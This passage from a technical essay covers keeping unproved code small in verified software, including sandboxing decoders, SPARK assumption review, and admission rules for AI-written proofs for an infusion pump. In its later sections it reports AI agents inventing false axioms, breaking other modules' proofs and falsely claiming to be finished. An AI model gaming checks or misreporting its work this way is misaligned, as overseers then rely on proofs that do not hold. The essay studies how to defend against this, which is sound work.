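The first three libraries ran in Tock, an operating system for small devices, on a processor that can fully confine them. The other three ran on Linux with a faster but weaker mechanism, which a malicious library could escape by getting the operating system to change its memory. The libpng figure is therefore the overhead of protection against a buggy decoder, and protection against a hostile one would need a stronger mechanism. In both settings, users also have to trust Omniglot (about 7,000 lines of Rust), the Rust compiler, and the tool that generates the declarations.

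### Pointers that carry their own limits

CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and SRI International, restricts individual pointers instead of whole regions of memory. It replaces each pointer with a capability, which contains an address, the range of memory it gives access to, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing. A program can shrink a capability's range but never enlarge it. The processor keeps a hidden tag for each capability and clears the tag if ordinary instructions modify the bytes, so a program can't forge a capability.

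The X-ray program would give the decoder a read-only capability for the file and a writable one for the 1,000 pixels. If the decoder tried to write to address 2000, the processor would raise an exception, even if the program and the decoder ran in the same process. This works against a hostile decoder only if the decoder can't get any other useful capability, so the trusted computing base includes the code that hands out capabilities as well as the processor.

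On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes up 128 bits, twice as many as an ordinary pointer. Developers have to recompile their software, occasionally change it, and run it on a CHERI processor, which few computers have. CHERI doesn't check whether a status code is legal in Rust, so a Rust program would still need checks like Omniglot's.

### Confining unsafe code to the core of an operating system

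Processes stay separate only if the operating system keeps them apart. In Linux and Windows, drivers generally run inside the kernel with access to all memory, so a faulty disk driver could overwrite the patient list just as the decoder did. In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, one invalid memory access in a driver crashed millions of Windows computers. People can verify drivers one at a time, as Zhao and colleagues did with theirs, but drivers make up about 70% of Linux's code.

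*Asterinas* (Peng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a kernel whose structure limits what a faulty driver can do. The kernel is written in Rust and supports more than 210 of Linux's system calls. Only its core, called OSTD, may contain unsafe code. The file systems, network protocols and drivers are all written in safe Rust and can reach the hardware only through OSTD's functions.

A component belongs in the core only if moving it out would make the core unsound or stop the rest of the system from doing its job. To apply this rule, Peng and colleagues ask whether code written entirely in safe Rust could break memory safety by misusing a resource. The interrupt controller stays in the core because a wrong command to it can reset a processor. Code outside the core can manage the network card if hardware called an IOMMU limits which memory the card can write to.

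The trusted core makes up 14.0% of the Asterinas code. By the same measure, the trusted share is 43.8% in Tock, 62.4% in Theseus and 66.1% in RedLeaf, three earlier kernels written in Rust. Asterinas performs about as well as Linux. On a benchmark of system calls, it scored 1.08 on average, where Linux is 1 and higher is better. It scored 1.17 with the Nginx web server, 1.31 with the Redis database and 0.85 with the SQLite database.

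The main drawback is having to write a new kernel from scratch. Asterinas took three years and more than 50 contributors, and Peng and colleagues doubt that an existing kernel could achieve the same result. Rust code inside Linux has to call a huge number of C functions, so its wrappers contain a lot of unsafe code. Some C and Rust conventions also conflict. For example, Rust allows a program to forget an object without cleaning it up, but forgetting the object that represents a Linux lock can lead to the use of freed memory.

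Peng and colleagues tested OSTD with a modified version of Rust's official detector for undefined behaviour, which finds errors only in the runs it observes. If the 14.0% applies to the whole repository of just over 100,000 lines, the core has about 14,000 lines, less than twice as many as the first verified version of seL4. Proving OSTD would therefore be a big but conceivable project. Asterinas also relies on the Rust compiler and core libraries, the firmware, the processor and the IOMMU.

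On such a kernel, a faulty disk driver couldn't overwrite the X-ray program's patient list unless OSTD or something beneath it was also faulty, but the driver could still deliver the wrong file.

### A wrong picture in the right format

Suppose the hospital runs the decoder in its own process behind a narrow wrapper, the program checks every value that comes back, and the kernel keeps the decoder and the program apart. The decoder could still return an X-ray image with left and right swapped.

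Every check passes because the count is right, every byte is a legitimate pixel and no other memory has changed. The program correctly displays the image it receives, and a surgeon may operate on the wrong side. A decoder that smoothed away a small dark spot would also pass. Narayan and colleagues chose image decoders for their sandbox partly because an attacker who took one over could at worst change how images look. That is a minor problem for most web pages but close to the worst possible failure for an X-ray program.

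Let *D*(*file*) be whatever the decoder computes, and *picture*(*file*) the image that the file format defines. The developers can prove

screen = *D*(*file*)

but the hospital needs

screen = *picture*(*file*)

Isolation does not show that *D* and *picture* are the same. Schuermann and colleagues make a similar point about Omniglot, which guarantees that a foreign library's true-or-false answer is either true or false, but not that it is correct.

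A run-time check can't easily confirm that the pixels are correct, because checking them against the file amounts to decoding it again. The program could run a second, independent decoder and compare the results. That roughly doubles the work, and the comparison must allow for small differences, since JPEG decoders don't all round numbers the same way. The comparison would also miss any error that both decoders share. Otherwise, somebody has to prove that the decoder is correct or weaken the specification to require only that the program display whatever the decoder returns.

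Isolation can at least limit how many images one bad file affects. A file that exploits a bug may take control of the decoder and alter every image decoded afterwards. Firefox's experimental version therefore used separate sandboxes for images from different websites, since a new sandbox for every image would have added too much overhead. Narayan and colleagues measured about two milliseconds to create a sandboxed process. A hospital program that opens one X-ray at a time can tolerate that delay and start a new decoder process for each file, so that a malicious file can alter only its own image.

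## How can the unproved part be kept small, counted and reviewed?

The hospital's X-ray program depends on an unproved decoder even after its developers have isolated it. A larger system may depend on dozens of unproved things, and somebody has to check each one again whenever the program or its surroundings change. Companies that write software for cars already keep records of such checks, because ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, requires evidence that the software meets its safety requirements. NVIDIA's published process for writing vehicle software in SPARK under this standard permits assumptions, unproved regions and suppressed messages, but each one creates extra work for the team.

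### From a failed proof to an assumption

Suppose a device counts milliseconds by running `Ticks := Ticks + 1`. `Ticks` can hold at most 2,147,483,647, which it reaches after almost 25 days. GNATprove can't prove that the addition never overflows, because nothing in the program limits how long the device runs.

Under NVIDIA's *Unit Implementation*, developers aim for no errors, no warnings and no check messages. They prove routines one at a time as they write them, starting with the simplest. If a proof fails, they first try ordinary repairs, such as giving the prover more time, adding loop invariants or splitting a complicated routine. They may also strengthen a precondition or weaken a postcondition, but only if the new contract still works for every caller, because changing the contract is also a common way to cheat.

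Developers may use an escape hatch only if these repairs aren't enough, and only if GNATprove hasn't found a counterexample that proves the routine wrong. For the tick counter, GNATprove would probably report 2,147,483,647 as a counterexample. That value is a real problem only if the device can run for 25 days without restarting, so a person has to find out whether it can.

Some escape hatches cover much more than others. An assumption can help prove any number of later checks, so AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* generally recommends the narrower `False_Positive` annotation for simple run-time checks. It recommends an assumption when several checks depend on one outside fact, because reviewers then have a single statement to read. `Skip_Proof` covers a whole routine, and NVIDIA's developers must explain why they couldn't reasonably suppress the individual messages instead.

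An annotation can also cover more than its author intended. One placed right after a loop applies to everything inside the loop, and one placed right after a routine's body applies to the whole body and the contract. GNATprove warns about annotations that no longer match any message, so a team can find and delete them.

The developers of the tick counter might write this:

```
-- @justify (Tick_Limit)
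pragma Assume (Ticks < Natural'Last,
   "The device restarts every night, so Ticks stays below 90 million. " &
   "GNATprove has no information about the restart schedule.");
Ticks := Ticks + 1;
```

NVIDIA asks for the weakest assumption that is enough for the proof. The nightly restart would justify assuming that `Ticks` is below 90 million, but the addition only needs room for one more tick. The text accompanying the assumption has to explain both why it is true and why GNATprove can't prove it. In one example in AdaCore's manual, the entire reason is "reviewed by John Smith", which gives a later reader someone to ask but no argument to check.

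The comment above the assumption gives it an identifier, so tests and review records can refer to it. This is useful because the assumption may become false without any change to the code. If the device's owner switches to monthly restarts, the proof will still succeed, but the counter will overflow before the month is over.

### What the reviewers ask

In NVIDIA's *Unit Verification*, reviewers search the source for every justification. They confirm that each one has an identifier and convincing explanations of why the failed check isn't a sign of a bug and why there was no straightforward way to satisfy the tool. Verification fails if the answer to any checklist question is less than a clear yes.

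The tick assumption passes the first test if the device really does restart every night. It would probably fail the second, because a small change to the code makes the assumption unnecessary:

```
if Ticks < Natural'Last then
   Ticks := Ticks + 1;
end if;
```

GNATprove can prove this version without help. The counter now stops at its maximum instead of overflowing, and the team has to decide whether the rest of the program still works correctly when that happens. Asking about alternatives therefore removes some true but unnecessary assumptions.

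Each justification must also link to tests that support it. In test builds, the compiler normally turns every `pragma Assume` into a run-time check. The check works well for an assumption about a calculation, because tests can try many inputs. It is nearly useless for the tick counter, because an hour-long test can't show what happens after 25 days. The device's maintenance schedule would be better evidence.

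NVIDIA's *Terminology* requires reviewers to have enough technical expertise and bars them from reviewing their own work. Each organisation can add further criteria for escape-hatch reviewers. But the process was designed for human authors, who can write only a limited number of justifications in a day. An agent like the one in AdaCore's drone trial can fill a program with justifications in minutes, and people would need far longer to read them all.

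### Rules for code without a proof

A team that turns off proof for a routine must add a comment explaining why, and explaining any use of global variables. It must also turn on all of the language's run-time checks inside the routine. Proved code can be compiled without these checks for speed, because GNATprove has shown that they can't fail, but GNATprove gives no such guarantee for the unproved routine. At the two strictest safety levels, a team that disables one of the checks in that routine must write a replacement by hand.

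Developers who turn off proof for a whole package must also explain why turning it off for individual routines wasn't enough. They are supposed to move out of the package any code that GNATprove can analyse.

CodePeer, a static analyser that looks for likely bugs without proving their absence, then examines the unproved code. Developers must fix or individually justify each of its medium and high warnings, and may not exclude any region from its analysis. Reviewers also check the code against GNATprove's assumptions about unanalysed routines. Like GNATprove, they check one routine at a time and assume that all the others follow the same rules.

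### Losing the "clean SPARK" label

NVIDIA calls a software unit "clean SPARK" if nothing in it needs this kind of manual review. A single assumption or unproved routine removes the label, which affects how much testing the unit needs.

ISO 26262 assigns safety levels from A to D, where D is the strictest. If a level D unit is clean SPARK and its requirements are all formal contracts, the team runs its tests and confirms that they pass, but doesn't have to measure how thoroughly they cover the code. If such a unit contains even one escape hatch, the team must also meet the level D coverage target by showing that each condition in each decision can affect the decision's outcome on its own.

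This gives developers a strong reason to avoid the first escape hatch in a unit but less reason to avoid the second, which adds only its own review and tests. It therefore makes sense to gather hatches in a few units that need thorough testing anyway and keep the others free of them. That fits well with isolating unproved code behind narrow interfaces. But the same incentive could lead a team to stop worrying about hatches in a unit that has already lost the label.

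### Giving every assumption to someone

Most of GNATprove's assumptions have no keyword in the program, so reviewers can't find them by searching the source. NVIDIA therefore goes through GNATprove's official list of them and assigns each one to a step in the process.

| GNATprove assumes that | How the process deals with it |
|---|---|
| People have reviewed every justification | Peer review |
| The program never runs out of memory | Routines that must return can't use heap memory, and a tool measures how much stack they use |
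| Floating-point arithmetic follows the IEEE standard | A coding rule forbids floating point, and exceptions need review |
| The compiler and GNATprove use the same settings | Both read them from one project file |
| Mutually dependent units go through the same analysis | A separate step looks for circular dependencies |
| Foreign code meets its contracts | The system's architects are responsible |
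| Concurrent tasks don't interfere with each other's data | The system's architects are responsible |

Forbidding floating point mostly removes the need for that assumption, and the shared project file makes mismatched settings unlikely. For foreign code, the table only identifies who has to deal with the problem. NVIDIA's *Prerequisites and Assumptions* assumes that non-Ada software obeys its contracts and doesn't explain how to check this. It also requires a guard region that stops the program if the stack grows too far. This prevents corrupted data, but a car's software may still stop working while the car is moving.

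A team that upgrades GNATprove needs to go through the list of assumptions again, even if its own code hasn't changed. AdaCore's current list has at least seven assumptions that NVIDIA's 2024 table lacks, including one about pointers that a program creates by reinterpreting other data.

### Deviations in C and audits in Rust

MISRA C has a longer tradition of recorded exceptions. Its rules are advisory, required or mandatory. Teams can decide not to apply an advisory rule, but they need a formal deviation to break a required rule and may never break a mandatory one. One mandatory rule in the 2012 edition forbids reading a local variable before it has been set.

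A MISRA deviation record identifies the rule and the place where the code breaks it, explains why breaking it is necessary, and covers the risks and precautions. Many deviations have similar reasons, so MISRA also has permits, which describe in advance a situation where breaking a particular rule can be acceptable. A team can cite a permit instead of writing the whole argument again, though it still has to record each deviation and confirm that the permit fits. Permits save paperwork, but they also make it easier to approve an exception without thinking.

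NVIDIA's process is more lenient than MISRA in that developers can justify an exemption even from coding rules it calls mandatory, if they address the reason for the rule. MISRA allows no exemptions from its mandatory rules, which suggests that a project can ban some escape hatches outright and allow others if each use is recorded.

The Rust tool cargo-geiger counts the uses of `unsafe` in a program and its dependencies. The count helps reviewers find unsafe code but doesn't show whether that code is correct. Mozilla's cargo-vet records who audited which version of a library and against what criteria, and it reports an error if a dependency has no acceptable audit. Auditors can review just the changes since the last audited version, and organisations can import each other's audits.

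A team that adopts cargo-vet for an existing project normally starts by exempting each dependency that nobody has audited, so the check passes immediately. This is a practical way to begin because any new dependency will need an audit, but a passing check means little until somebody has looked at the list of exemptions.

### What each proved claim depends on

A list of assumptions is more useful if it also shows which proofs need each one. In *Explicit Assumptions* (2014), Kanig, Chapman and colleagues proposed that verification tools produce this information automatically. Some of them had worked on a large SPARK application they call Project X. Its user-interface program had 61,000 lines of SPARK and 26,000 lines of C, and experts had worked out by hand what the SPARK proofs assumed about the C code.

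They came up with ten assumptions and a way to check each one. A generator produced the data types for both languages from one description, so they would match. A MISRA checker looked for uninitialised variables and forbidden memory allocation. People reviewed which data each C routine used, and tests looked for run-time errors. One assumption SPARK makes is that a called routine always sets its outputs. A C routine that changed the appearance of an "off" button therefore had to set its error status at the start, and the reviewers' checklist included this requirement.

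Kanig and colleagues report that this worked reliably, but give no defect counts. They also say maintaining the evidence took a lot of time, money and paperwork over the life of the project, and that they would have liked less C code.

Their proposal is for each verification tool to output its results in the form

*A*₁ ∧ *A*₂ ∧ … ∧ *A*ₙ → *C*

where *C* is the proved claim and the *A*s are the assumptions behind it. Suppose the main routine of the X-ray program calls `LoadImage`, which calls the unproved decoder, and then prints the patient list. Let Effects(*R*) mean that routine *R* changes only the data its contract allows. Leaving out some other conditions, the verifier would produce

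Effects(`Decode`) → Effects(`LoadImage`)

Effects(`LoadImage`) → the main routine has no run-time errors

A simple program can follow these arrows and find that the claim about the main routine depends on Effects(`Decode`), even though the main routine never calls the decoder directly. If someone discovers that the decoder writes outside its array, the same program can list every claim that has lost its support. The team might then move the decoder to a separate process, which provides new evidence for Effects(`Decode`), and nobody has to redo the proofs that depend on it.

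Evidence for a precondition, by contrast, has to come from the routine's callers. The tool must find every caller, including any in C, which requires analyzing the whole program.

The scheme uses short labels like Effects(`Decode`) instead of full formulas. *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2012) had earlier described attaching formulas to program points so that tests could cover whatever a static checker had assumed. Formulas are more precise, but labels are much easier for different tools to exchange. Kanig and colleagues leave out the correctness of the verifier, compiler and hardware, since every claim depends on these.

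GNATprove now has an `--assumptions` switch that lists some of the assumptions its proofs rely on. AdaCore describes the list as partial. It covers assumptions about called routines that are unanalysed or only partly proved, but not assumptions about callers, so it would omit a C routine that calls SPARK code with bad arguments.

### Which numbers to report

The easiest measure is the number of escape hatches. It is useful for comparing two versions of the same program, because a sudden increase shows that something has changed. But an author can easily lower the count by joining ten assumptions into one with "and". The count also gives every assumption equal weight, although a single `assume false` does more damage than a hundred true assumptions about the size of an integer.

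Counting lines of unproved code gives a better idea of how much reviewers have to read. By this measure, C made up 30% of Project X's user-interface program. But every proof in the program may depend on a one-line axiom.

With assumption tracking, reviewers can count how many proved claims depend on each hatch. An unproved routine that prints a number may affect little else, while a false contract for memory allocation could affect nearly the whole program. Reviewers could use this count to decide what to check first. But it doesn't measure how likely an assumption is to be false, so a well-tested allocator might deserve less attention than a new routine with three callers.

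The number of proved checks is the least informative count, because it leaves out everything the verifier didn't analyse. The tool adacovex (2026) runs GNATprove on Ada projects and grades the results. According to the public ledger of adacovex's own proofs, GNATprove proved all 876 checks in 56 analysed units, with no justified messages. The tool gives itself the top grade, Platinum.

Further down, the ledger has an audit of 196 units that GNATprove skipped. Many of them read files, use the network or start other programs. Others only handle text and numbers, and the developers left some of these out because GNATprove couldn't prove everything in them. One function still had eight unproved checks with three times the usual proof effort. Had it been included, the headline would have included at least eight failures.

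If "unit" means the same in both counts, GNATprove analysed 56 of 252 units, or 22%. But the audit dates from 22 August 2026 and the 876 checks come from a later run, so this percentage is only a rough guide. The status line also reports no `SPARK_Mode (Off)`, but the ledger lists two packages that have it, perhaps because the status line covers only the analysed units.

The number of checks isn't a stable measure of progress. An earlier headline figure of 509 was wrong, and a new run on the same code found 369. When the developers added nine functions to the proof, the total rose by 233. When they simplified another function, the total fell by one, although nothing had become less certain.

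adacovex's developers deserve credit for publishing all of this, including their reasons for leaving code out. They have also added a check that allows `SPARK_Mode (Off)` in those two packages and nowhere else, so the number can't grow unnoticed. A fairer headline would put the skipped units next to the proved checks.

### Reducing the number of assumptions

Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, tried to reduce the number of assumptions in Verus proofs written by language models. They tested this on doubly linked lists, in which every element records which elements come before and after it. Proofs about these lists are difficult because inserting an element also changes its neighbours, and the list is briefly inconsistent during the insertion.

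Their first two proofs, for a version that stores the elements in an array, had only nine and six `assume` statements but covered only part of the list's behaviour. They then worked with Claude on a complete proof of the same version, which started with 75 `assume` statements. Stating explicitly that the list has no loops removed 17, and keeping better track of what each step had established removed another 44. Giving direct examples of objects that had been assumed to exist removed three more. The last 11 all concerned the link between the number of steps taken along the list and an element's position in the abstract sequence. Claude couldn't prove these, and it needed hours of reasoning and repeated reminders to get that far.

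The researchers then turned their experience into a skill, which is a folder of instructions and examples that an agent can load. Different models used it to produce these proofs:

| List | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 612 | 10 |
| Array | Claude 4.8 Max, asked for a full proof | 0 | 0 | 2,259 | 50 |
| Array | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 1,539 | 40 |
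| Array | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 1,122 | 20 |
| Rust standard library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 485 | 10 |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 762 | 10 |

Two of the runs eliminated every assumption, so at least some of the earlier assumptions were unnecessary. Each run was a single attempt, and the two successful runs used a stronger model and took longer, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions.

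The last two rows also have no `assume` statements, but their proofs are much weaker because the agent left most or all of the code that changes the list unproved and described its behaviour with axioms. Antoneac and colleagues point out that the standard-library proof can't expose bugs in the list's actual code. In the run with 18 assumptions, the unproved code included the routine that links elements together, the most important part of the structure. Anyone who counted only `assume` statements would rank the two library proofs equal to the complete ones.

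Even the two complete proofs guarantee different things. One specifies the exact order of the elements after each operation. The other shows that a program can reach the first and last elements from each other, but guarantees little about the order in between. An agent can therefore remove assumptions by proving less, so comparing assumption counts is fair only if the contracts are the same.

Android is a far larger example. In November 2025, Google said that about 4% of Android's Rust code was inside `unsafe` blocks. It had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in around five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. It estimated roughly a thousand vulnerabilities per million lines for C and C++. Some of this difference could be due to age, since people have had longer to find bugs in the C and C++ code, but age alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. At 4%, five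 million lines would still contain about 200,000 lines of unsafe code, which is a lot to review.

### Forty assumptions at one percent each

Suppose a program has 40 assumptions, reviewers have checked them all, and each still has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one assumption is wrong is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

A program with 40 assumptions, each 99% certain, has about a one in three chance of containing a false one. If the team removed 30 of the assumptions, the chance would fall to about 10%. If it kept all 40 but halved the error rate through better reviews, the chance would fall only to about 18%.

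The 1% rate is made up, and none of these projects measured how often its reviewed assumptions turned out to be false. The rate is probably much higher for assumptions that an agent adds after a failed proof. In the earlier illustration, 20% of such assumptions were false, and at that rate at least one of 40 is almost certainly false.

The assumptions may not be independent, either. If all 40 are about one C library, the same engineer may have written them from the same manual. A misprint in the manual or an update to the library could then make many of them false at once. If each assumption has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false ranges from 1%, if they are always false together, to 40%, if no two are ever false together. The average number of false assumptions is 0.4 in every case.

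Shared causes make the 33% figure too pessimistic in this example, but they also make backups less reliable. Suppose a device is dangerous only if two particular assumptions are both wrong. The chance of that is 1 in 10,000 if the errors are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if they share a cause. Reviews can also fail together. NVIDIA's *Software Unit Verification Checklists* require each reviewer to complete a separate checklist, which makes it harder for one person to copy another's answers. Separate checklists would help much less if the same language model wrote the justifications and filled in every checklist, because it might make the same mistake each time.

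## What admission rule should a gatekeeper apply?

A gatekeeper that can find escape hatches still needs a rule for handling them. It could refuse every hatch in the program, or only those in the AI's own code. It could also let a person approve each one, or be stricter about some components than others.

An invented example helps to compare these rules. Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein, and an AI writes the controller. The specification says that the motor must never run faster than 5 millilitres per hour. The controller needs three things that its verifier can't check:

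- a register that holds the latest reading from a flow sensor
- a radio library that receives new settings from a nurse's tablet, which the chip's vendor supplies as compiled C code
- a memory allocator, which makes room for incoming messages by turning raw bytes into typed objects

| Rule | Verdict on the controller | What people review |
|---|---|---|
| No hatch anywhere | Refused | The specification |
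| Approval by a named person | Admitted once someone has approved every hatch | The specification and every justification |
| Stricter rules for critical components | Depends on which component contains the hatch | The specification, the classification, the barriers between components, and any hatches allowed |
| No hatch in generated code, but a fixed trusted layer | Admitted if it reaches the sensor, radio and memory through the layer | The specification and the layer |

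### No hatch anywhere

This rule covers the controller and every library it uses. It would accept the dose calculation, which only does arithmetic, but not the whole program.

The team could remove some hatches. It could reserve fixed space for eight messages instead of using an allocator, or prove an allocator correct, as the hash map proof in Philipp's SPARK collection does. Someone with the source code and enough time could also verify a radio library. But the sensor always needs at least one unproved statement, because the link between the register and the real flow is a physical fact.

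The rule is already practical for programs that only compute. In *P3* (2026), a model plans a Lean program together with its proof. The model may use only Lean's standard axioms and may not change the specification.

AI may also extend the rule's reach. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many AI agents working in parallel to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the processor. The development has 1.6 million lines, but people don't have to trust most of its specifications, because the proof of the top-level theorem fails if an internal specification conflicts with another part of the kernel. An automatic build lists the axioms the theorem depends on, so readers can see what remains unproved.

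The rule fails when people need the product anyway. The pump's team could move the sensor code into a separate C program that passes readings to the controller as ordinary input. The controller would contain no hatch and could pass the gate. But the pump would still depend on the sensor code, and nobody would have written down what that code must do.

### Approval by a named person

Under this rule, the gate admits a hatch only if a named engineer has approved its justification. NVIDIA's review process works roughly like this for human authors. The nearest example with AI authors is Philipp's SPARK project, which uses written instructions and human review.

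Philipp automated part of this in a later project, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*. Each program has a manifest that lists every hatch and the reason for it, and a tool reports a failure if the manifest and the code differ. The tool can't check whether the reasons are good. When Philipp's agents planted defects to test the safeguards, the proved checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools and procedures around them had six gaps. The agents fixed the gaps, but the guards still run under the same account as the agents they guard against.

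The pump shows how a reasonable approval can go wrong. Suppose this routine sets the motor's speed, in hundredths of a millilitre per hour:

```
method SetMotor(rate: int)
  requires 0 <= rate <= 500
```

The verifier can't prove that a new rate arriving by radio is at most 500. The agent adds `assume 0 <= rate <= 500` and justifies it by saying that the tablet's app never sends a higher rate. That may well be true when the engineer approves the assumption, but a later version of the app, or an attacker, could send 5,000.

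The number of requests is another problem. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that requests to confirm an AI agent's actions cause fatigue, and that people tend to ignore them. An engineer who reviews dozens of justifications a day may also stop reading them carefully.

### Stricter rules for critical components

Here the team sorts components by how much harm they could do. It might refuse every escape hatch in the dose control, accept approved hatches in the radio code, and require no proof for the screen.

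This works only if there are barriers between the components, because otherwise a bug in the screen code could overwrite the dose. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system with such barriers. Its network driver is unproved, but the seL4 kernel confines it. The proofs don't depend on the driver, only on the layout of the system's eight isolated components, among other numbered assumptions. The pump's team could confine the vendor's radio library in the same way.

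The team could also misclassify a component, for example by treating the radio code as harmless because it only carries messages. A message can change the dose, so the dose control has to check every message as if an attacker had sent it.

A bigger problem is that how critical a component is doesn't determine whether it can do without an escape hatch. The dose control is the most critical part of the pump, but it needs the sensor, so a strict ban there would forbid the one hatch that nobody can remove.

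NVIDIA's process comes closest to this rule, but it uses safety levels mainly to decide how much testing a component needs. In Philipp's SPARK collection, the strength of the proofs depended on how hard each component was to model, not on the consequences of a mistake.

### A fixed trusted layer

Under this rule, generated code must not contain hatches, but it may call a fixed set of modules that do, which people review separately. For the pump, these modules might provide `SetMotor` and routines to read the flow, exchange messages and reserve memory. The gate admits a controller that reaches the hardware only through these routines and provably meets their preconditions. It rejects a controller that declares the sensor register itself, even if the declaration is correct.

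Several proposals from 2026 follow this pattern. Odersky and colleagues have agents write their actions as short programs in a restricted form of the language Scala. They say that escape hatches such as unchecked type conversions "must be forbidden in untrusted agent code". A library module may use them if a programmer marks it as safe and takes responsibility for it. An agent can reach files, networks and other programs only through a library. The reusable part of the system is about 1,000 lines long.

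In *LACUNA* (2026), a program leaves a hole for a model to fill, and the model's code can use only the resources available at that point. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes that AI write the code that connects modules that people have certified. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) applies a similar rule to proofs about the timing of real-time systems. Its agents may write the body of a proof and import trusted libraries, but may not change anything else. The script that enforces this is trusted and unverified.

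### Why the trusted layer is the best default

Agents tend to assume whatever they have just failed to prove. The author of a layer can write its contracts before anyone knows which program will need them, so a failed proof can't influence their contents.

The rule also makes agents look for alternatives, which often exist. The pump's agent can't assume that the new rate is at most 500, so it has to write ordinary code that checks the rate and ignores the message if the rate is higher. The check takes one line and also protects the patient from the attacker.

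*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that such a rule needs mechanical enforcement. The team worked on Curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. People supplied the code, the contracts of its public routines and a fixed set of trusted facts. An agent had to write the internal contracts and proofs that connect them.

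In an early experiment, where the agent wrote only the proofs, a mechanical check prevented changes to the specification. The rules against inventing axioms and breaking other modules were only in the prompt. The specification stayed the same through all 451 rounds, but the agent invented 11 axioms, ten of them false, and broke proofs in other modules in five cases. Under one of the false axioms, any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it hadn't needed the axioms.

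Sun and colleagues then built eight mechanical gates. With these, an agent wrote both the internal contracts and the proofs in 11.4 hours, for about $467. The result depends on 48 axioms, all from the trusted library. A run of the same model without the gates and supporting tools cost $1,117, and the model claimed to have finished when its code still had seven errors. These are single runs, and the researchers developed the gates on this same library. They point out that the gates can't rule out a trick nobody has thought of.

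Curve25519-dalek only does calculations, so it doesn't test whether a layer works for programs that affect the outside world. Experiments by Odersky and colleagues do test this, although their language checks what a program may access, not whether it computes the right answer. The researchers tried to get two models to reveal secret files, in 131 trials each. Neither model revealed any secrets with the language's protection, while without it the models kept the secrets in 98.5% and 91.6% of trials.

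The restrictions had little effect on the agents' ordinary work. On simulated customer-service tasks, agents did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than with the usual way of calling tools. On a benchmark of software bugs, the one model tested fixed 41.7% of them, compared with 43.3% without the restrictions. The pump needs full proofs of correctness combined with a layer for real devices, and neither project has both.

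A shared layer can also save a lot of reviewing. Suppose the company's agents write 200 programs with 10 hatches each. Approving every hatch individually would take 2,000 reviews. A shared layer with 100 routines would take 100. Reviews of the layer should be more thorough because so many programs depend on each routine, but even if each takes ten times as long, the total is half as much work.

### Objections to the layer

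**The layer's contracts may be wrong.** If the contract for `ReadFlow` specifies millilitres per hour but the sensor reports millilitres per minute, every controller that uses it will make the same mistake. Teams that wrote their own sensor code might have made different mistakes. But the sensor needs a contract under any rule that admits the pump, and with a shared layer, engineers can test that contract thoroughly against the real device and correct it for everyone at once.

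Reviewers can also look for known warning signs. Sun and colleagues' agent invented 11 axioms, all of which asserted something about a result with no precondition connecting that result to the inputs. But reviewers can't tell from such a pattern whether a sensor uses hours or minutes.

**New devices need new routines.** If the next model of the pump has a battery gauge, the agent can't finish the controller until someone extends the layer. The agent should at least be able to request the extension. Sun and colleagues' agent can report that an internal contract is false, and their system accepts the report if a machine-checked counterexample supports it. The need for a battery routine can't be proved this way, so a person has to decide whether to add one.

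These requests bring back some of the original danger, because an agent may ask for a contract that promises what its proof is missing. The reviewer should therefore write the contract from the gauge's data sheet, not the agent's wording.

**An AI may write the layer too.** This already happens with trusted components. Claude helped write the configuration that isolates the components in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software problems, models wrote the specifications and axioms, which had to pass a series of checks, but some of the auditors were also language models.

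*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* gives a reason for caution. Agents wrote the trusted parsers, which read the input files, and no person reviewed them. To check one parser's tests, agents deliberately added 18 errors to the parser, and the tests missed 15. Three of those could have made the system accept a false claim, for example by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". A separate review found no such error in the original parser, and 101 new tests now catch all 18.

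An AI can probably write a good layer, but tests by the same AI are weak evidence that the layer is good. For the pump, people should read every contract, and the tests should use the real sensor and motor.

**A powerful routine can do the work of a hatch.** Suppose someone adds this to the layer:

```
method {:extern} Confirm(p: bool)
  ensures p
```

An agent could call `Confirm(0 <= rate <= 500)` and then rely on the condition as if it had written `assume`, and the gate would find only an ordinary call. The proof stays valid if `Confirm` is a run-time check that stops the program whenever the condition is false. If `Confirm` does nothing, it is as much an escape hatch as `assume`.

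A routine that writes any value to any address is just as dangerous. An accurate contract would have to allow the routine to change all of memory, so after each call the verifier could prove nothing about the dose. A contract that allowed fewer changes would be false, and an agent could use the routine to overwrite the dose limit from inside a fully proved program. Odersky and colleagues have a similar problem with external commands. Their language can't control what another program does once an agent has started it, so they recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox.

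The layer should therefore offer `ReadFlow` instead of a general routine for reading registers. No routine should guarantee a condition that its caller chose, unless it tests that condition first. However, narrow routines are harder to reuse, so new devices will need more of them.

**Reviewers become the bottleneck.** The layer saves work only if programs have a lot in common. If each of the 200 programs needed five routines of its own, the layer would have 1,000. At ten times the effort of reviewing a hatch, reviewing these routines would take five times as much work as approving all 2,000 hatches separately. The company would then be tempted to add a few very general routines, which are the most dangerous kind. A layer suits a company that makes several similar pumps much better than one that writes drivers for hundreds of unrelated devices.

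The company would also need parts of the other rules. A named person should approve each change to the layer, and the radio library should run behind a barrier.

### Does a proof only move the problem?

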